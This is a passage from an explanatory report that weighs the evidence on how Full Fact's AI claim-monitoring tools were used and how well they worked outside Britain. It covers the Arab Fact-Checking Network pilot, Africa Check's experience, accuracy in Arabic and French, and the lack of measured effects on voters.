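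No American newsroom appears to have said publicly that it used the tools for the midterms. Full Fact's review of 2025 (Full Fact, 2026) reports no American users, and its section on AI is about the charity's European prebunking project, but the offer came only a few weeks before the end of that year.

In August 2026, five fact-checking organisations (FactCheck.org, Lead Stories, PolitiFact, AFP and Factchequeado) began a joint weekly newsletter about election claims. Duke's *Fact Checking Midterms* presents it as the first joint campaign of its kind among American fact-checkers and does not mention Full Fact. Some of the five may still have been using Full Fact's tools, since a newsletter announcement would not necessarily list monitoring software. Full Fact offered its tools for the midterms, but there is no evidence yet that fact-checkers used them.

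## What did users report, and how strong is the evidence?

The most systematic evidence from users comes from a pilot with the Arab Fact-Checking Network, not from an election. Members used the tools in Arabic between 2023 and 2025, and Full Fact published the results on 3 March 2026.

### The Arab pilot

More than 25 organisations took part. Saja Mortada, the network's manager, wrote in Poynter (2024) that they came from 11 Arab countries. PublicTechnology's *AI tool to help fact-check election claims* lists nine countries where fact-checkers were using the tools that year: Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Palestine, Sudan, Tunisia and Yemen. One of the network's editors trained the members, according to her ARIJ staff profile, *Fatima Bani Ahmad* (2023).

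Fifteen organisations completed one survey before they used the tools and another afterwards. The results describe 2024, when members were actively using the software.

| What organisations reported | Number out of 15 | Share of 25 users if no others would have said the same |
|---|---|---|
| Work was significantly faster and claims were easier to find | 13 | 52% |
| They could monitor more media outlets | 13 | 52% |
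| They could fact-check speeches live | 12 | 48% |
| They could do so for the first time | 7 | 28% |
| They could extract claims in under an hour | 8 | 32% |
| Full Fact AI became their main monitoring tool | 5 | 20% |

The last column shows the results if we assume the worst about the organisations, at least ten of them, that did not complete both surveys. Full Fact does not explain why they are missing. Some may have disliked the tools and stopped using them. Others may have had no time for surveys, since some Arab fact-checking groups are small, mostly volunteer teams, according to the Arab Fact-Checkers Network's *Enhancing the Organisational Framework of Arab Fact-Checking Initiatives*. Even on the worst assumption, about half of the users found their work went faster.

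The result for live fact-checking is the most convincing, because an editor knows whether her team had ever checked a speech live before, though she may misjudge how many hours a tool has saved. The result is also plausible because the software's live transcript removes much of the work of listening and typing.

The evidence for time saved is much weaker. Full Fact compares one organisation that could work in under an hour before the pilot with eight afterwards, but the figures measure different tasks. The first is based on how long media monitoring took per day, and the second on how long it took to extract claims from interviews and speeches, which is only part of monitoring. A team that spends three hours a day following the news, including 40 minutes pulling claims out of a speech, would count as "over an hour" before and "under an hour" after, even if the software had saved it no time.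 Some of the improvement is probably real, since 13 organisations said they worked faster, but the survey gives no reliable estimate of its size.

All of these results are self-reports. Nobody appears to have timed the teams, and Full Fact gives no usage records, such as how often each organisation searched for claims or transcribed a speech. The respondents may have wanted to please a supplier whose tools they hoped to keep. Full Fact published the findings itself, in an article where it also says it is looking for new funding. It reports no complaints and does not say what the other two organisations thought about speed.

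There was also no comparison group, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. Most accredited fact-checkers worldwide were already using AI to support their research, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of Fact Checkers 2023* (2024). Some Arab organisations also had a second specialised tool, DALIL. EU Neighbours South's *AI-driven platform launched to accelerate Arabic language fact-checking* reported in January 2023 that eight fact-checking organisations in the region were the first to adopt it and would help train its model over the following year. If any of them were also in Full Fact's pilot, they may have had trouble separating the effects of the two tools.

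On the other hand, Mortada said at DALIL's launch that fact-checkers had no tools in Arabic. Teams that had been doing everything by hand could plausibly gain a lot from their first specialised software. The Arab Fact-Checkers Network's *AI generated challenges for fact checkers in the Arab world* also reports that Arab fact-checkers in the network's focus groups said AI tools streamlined their work, but they were discussing AI tools in general.

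A fairer test would have given half of the members access first and the other half a few months later. If only the first group had improved before the second got access, the tools would be the most likely cause.

### The loss of access

The network's members lost the tools in 2025, when Google's funding ended. Rawan Damen, ARIJ's director general, said the loss had reversed their progress, "reverting our specialists to labor-intensive manual workflows". Full Fact says many organisations reported a negative effect on their work, but gives no number. The five that had relied mainly on Full Fact AI for monitoring presumably had the most to replace.

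Damen is not a neutral witness, because ARIJ had paid for the tools and led the pilot, and she was calling for new funding. Her account is still plausible, because a team that relies on automatic transcripts will need more time when it has to listen to every speech again.

The withdrawal made it possible to check the survey by asking the 15 organisations the same questions again after a few months without the tools. If live fact-checking had fallen and monitoring hours had risen, there would be much stronger evidence that the tools caused the original improvement. Full Fact does not appear to have published such a follow-up. In March 2026 it was still looking for money to restore access.

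### Fact-checks found with the tools

Full Fact gives two figures for the number of fact-checks that came out of the Arab pilot. The March 2026 article says members published more than 145 fact-checks with the tools' support over four months, on subjects including politics, the economy and gender. Full Fact's AI page says they published over 200 about claims found with the tools.

Full Fact's description of its tools already included the larger number, 200, on 11 February 2025, more than a year before the 145 appeared. The most likely explanation is that the 200 covers the whole pilot up to that point and the 145 covers its four busiest or best-documented months. This is a guess, because Full Fact doesn't give dates for either count.

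The 145 fact-checks average about 36 a month, or between one and two a month for each of 25 organisations. That is a modest number, though it could be a large part of a volunteer team's output. Full Fact does not say how many fact-checks these organisations published before the pilot, or how many of the 145 they would have written anyway. The figure therefore shows that fact-checkers used the tools in published work, but not that they published more.

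Better tools don't necessarily lead to more output. Full Fact had its own software throughout 2024 and 2025, but it reported over 1,000 fact-checks for 2024 in its trustees' report and 643 for 2025 in its annual review. The two totals may not include the same kinds of article. How much a newsroom publishes also depends on its staff, its budget and how long each check takes.

In an undated interview with Computing, Andy Dudfield of Full Fact credited its models with 25% of Africa Check's fact-checks. That figure comes from the supplier, not from Africa Check, and Dudfield did not say which offices he meant or how the share was calculated. He spoke of claims identified by "some form of AI model", which could include early prototypes.

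Africa Check has made a similar claim without giving a percentage. According to Citizen Digital's *Africa Check, Google.org partner to fight false information using AI*, it said the tool led directly to published fact-checks and helped it check incorrect statements that might otherwise have gone unchallenged. This supports the general point that the tools produced usable leads. The 25% figure is best treated as one executive's estimate, and it may be well out of date.

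### Accuracy in different languages

Software that looks for claims can flag a sentence that contains nothing to check, or miss one that contains a checkable claim. Users see the false alarms on screen but rarely notice the missed claims, because the software has filtered them out. A team can therefore be happy with a tool that misses many claims, so a proper accuracy test has to include sentences the software discarded.

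The clearest published score is still the F1 of 0.83 from 2018, for an older classifier working on English subtitles. Full Fact has since described its improved claim matching as "far more accurate" than a simpler version, without giving a number. It does not appear to have published error rates for French or Arabic. The "Limitations" passage on its AI page covers the continuing need for human experts, but not how often the software is wrong.

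Arabic is a demanding test for the tools because news bulletins and official speeches are mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, the region's shared formal language, while people in interviews and online videos often speak a local dialect. The labelling and review by local fact-checkers were meant to help the models recognise claims in both and handle political context and local references. This preparation was sensible, but Full Fact has not said how well it worked for each dialect. The tools could do well on a minister's formal speech and badly on a Tunisian phone-in, and a single average score for Arabic would hide the difference.

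Such tests are possible. *MultiCW*, by Hyben, Kula and colleagues, presents a public set of 123,722 text samples in 16 languages for testing whether a program can pick out claims worth checking. Half the samples are informal and half are formal, so developers can see whether a model works on both. Full Fact's classifier has a slightly different task, labelling types of claim, but Full Fact could publish its results by language in the same way.

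Outside researchers have studied how people use the tools, but no independent study appears to have measured their accuracy abroad. Larraz and colleagues interviewed five project leaders and engineers who developed fact-checking tools at Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab, an American university group. They found that results varied considerably between newsrooms, but they did not interview any foreign licensees.

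Irene Larraz also wrote a chapter on Africa Check in *Digitisation, AI and Algorithms in African Journalism and Media Contexts* (ed. Dralega, 2024). The chapter is the most useful outside account of the tools' language problems. Larraz, who also works for the Spanish fact-checker Newtral, interviewed three people at Africa Check in the first half of 2022, including Kate Wilkinson, then the deputy chief editor, who had joined Full Fact by June 2022.

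Africa Check's office in Senegal was not using the tools at that time, because there were too few labelled sentences in French to train them. Another weakness was transcription, which Wilkinson said was difficult in countries where many members of parliament do not speak English as their first language. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", it can label and match the sentence correctly and still give the fact-checker a claim that nobody made.

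Larraz found that fact-checkers did not always apply the labelling criteria in the same way. This makes a model's accuracy harder to achieve and to measure, because people judge its output against those labels.

Some of these problems have probably eased. By 2024, fact-checkers were using the tools in French, and PublicTechnology listed Senegal among the countries where they were used. Africa Check's staff also praised the transcription tool after the South African campaign that year, but praise from users in South Africa is weak evidence of how well the tool handles other accents.

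Fact-checkers have also complained more generally about AI in languages that technology companies neglect. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI is already helping fact-checkers*, published in April 2024, is based on interviews in Norway, Georgia and Ghana. Tamar Kintsurashvili, editor of the Georgian organisation MythDetector, said an AI system for finding repeated false content made wrong matches because its developers had not trained it in Georgian. She saw most of these errors in a Facebook dashboard, not in Full Fact's software.

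Rabiu Alhassan, the founder of GhanaFact, told the Reuters Institute that many AI tools reflect a Western perspective and that Ghana's more than 100 local languages add to the difficulty. He said his organisation would not use AI to do actual fact-checks. GhanaFact's later use of Full Fact's tools in Ghana's election is consistent with this, because it used them to find claims. His point about local languages also applies to those tools, which did not work in any of Ghana's local languages.

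Arab fact-checkers have described similar problems with general AI tools and with their own chatbots. In DW Akademie's *AI in the Middle East*, Moath Althaher, who founded the fact-checking platform Fatabyyano, says Arabic models learn from less data than English ones, and the data is of lower quality. Youssef Al-Amin of the Lebanese platform Sawab says his team still gives its AI assistant most instructions in English because the assistant makes more mistakes in Arabic. Transcription tools can be even worse in smaller languages. The Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries’ languages alive* reports that they are "essentially useless" to journalists in the Philippines who work in regional languages.

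None of these people was assessing Full Fact AI. Their experience is a good reason to test the tools separately in each language, but it is not evidence that the tools fail in any particular language.

### Effects on voters

Nobody appears to have measured whether the tools changed what voters abroad believed or how they voted. Full Fact says the Arab network's members reach more than 6 million followers. That figure covers more than 35 organisations, including some that may never have used the tools, and it may count the same person more than once. It also does not show how many people read any of the 145 fact-checks.

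To measure an effect on voters, researchers would have to show fact-checks to some people but not others and compare what the two groups believed. They would also need to know which fact-checks would have appeared late, or not at all, without the software.

Corrections are one effect of fact-checking that can be counted. In Britain, Full Fact reports that politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others corrected or clarified 74 claims in 2025. In one case, its tools flagged a claim that the UK had the world's 12th-largest "female health gap" and helped staff find where others had repeated it. The House of Commons library, the Scottish government and the medical journals the Lancet and the BMJ were among those that issued corrections. A correction shows that a fact-check had an effect outside the newsroom, though not that any voter changed their mind. Full Fact has not published a comparable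 count for the organisations that use its tools abroad.
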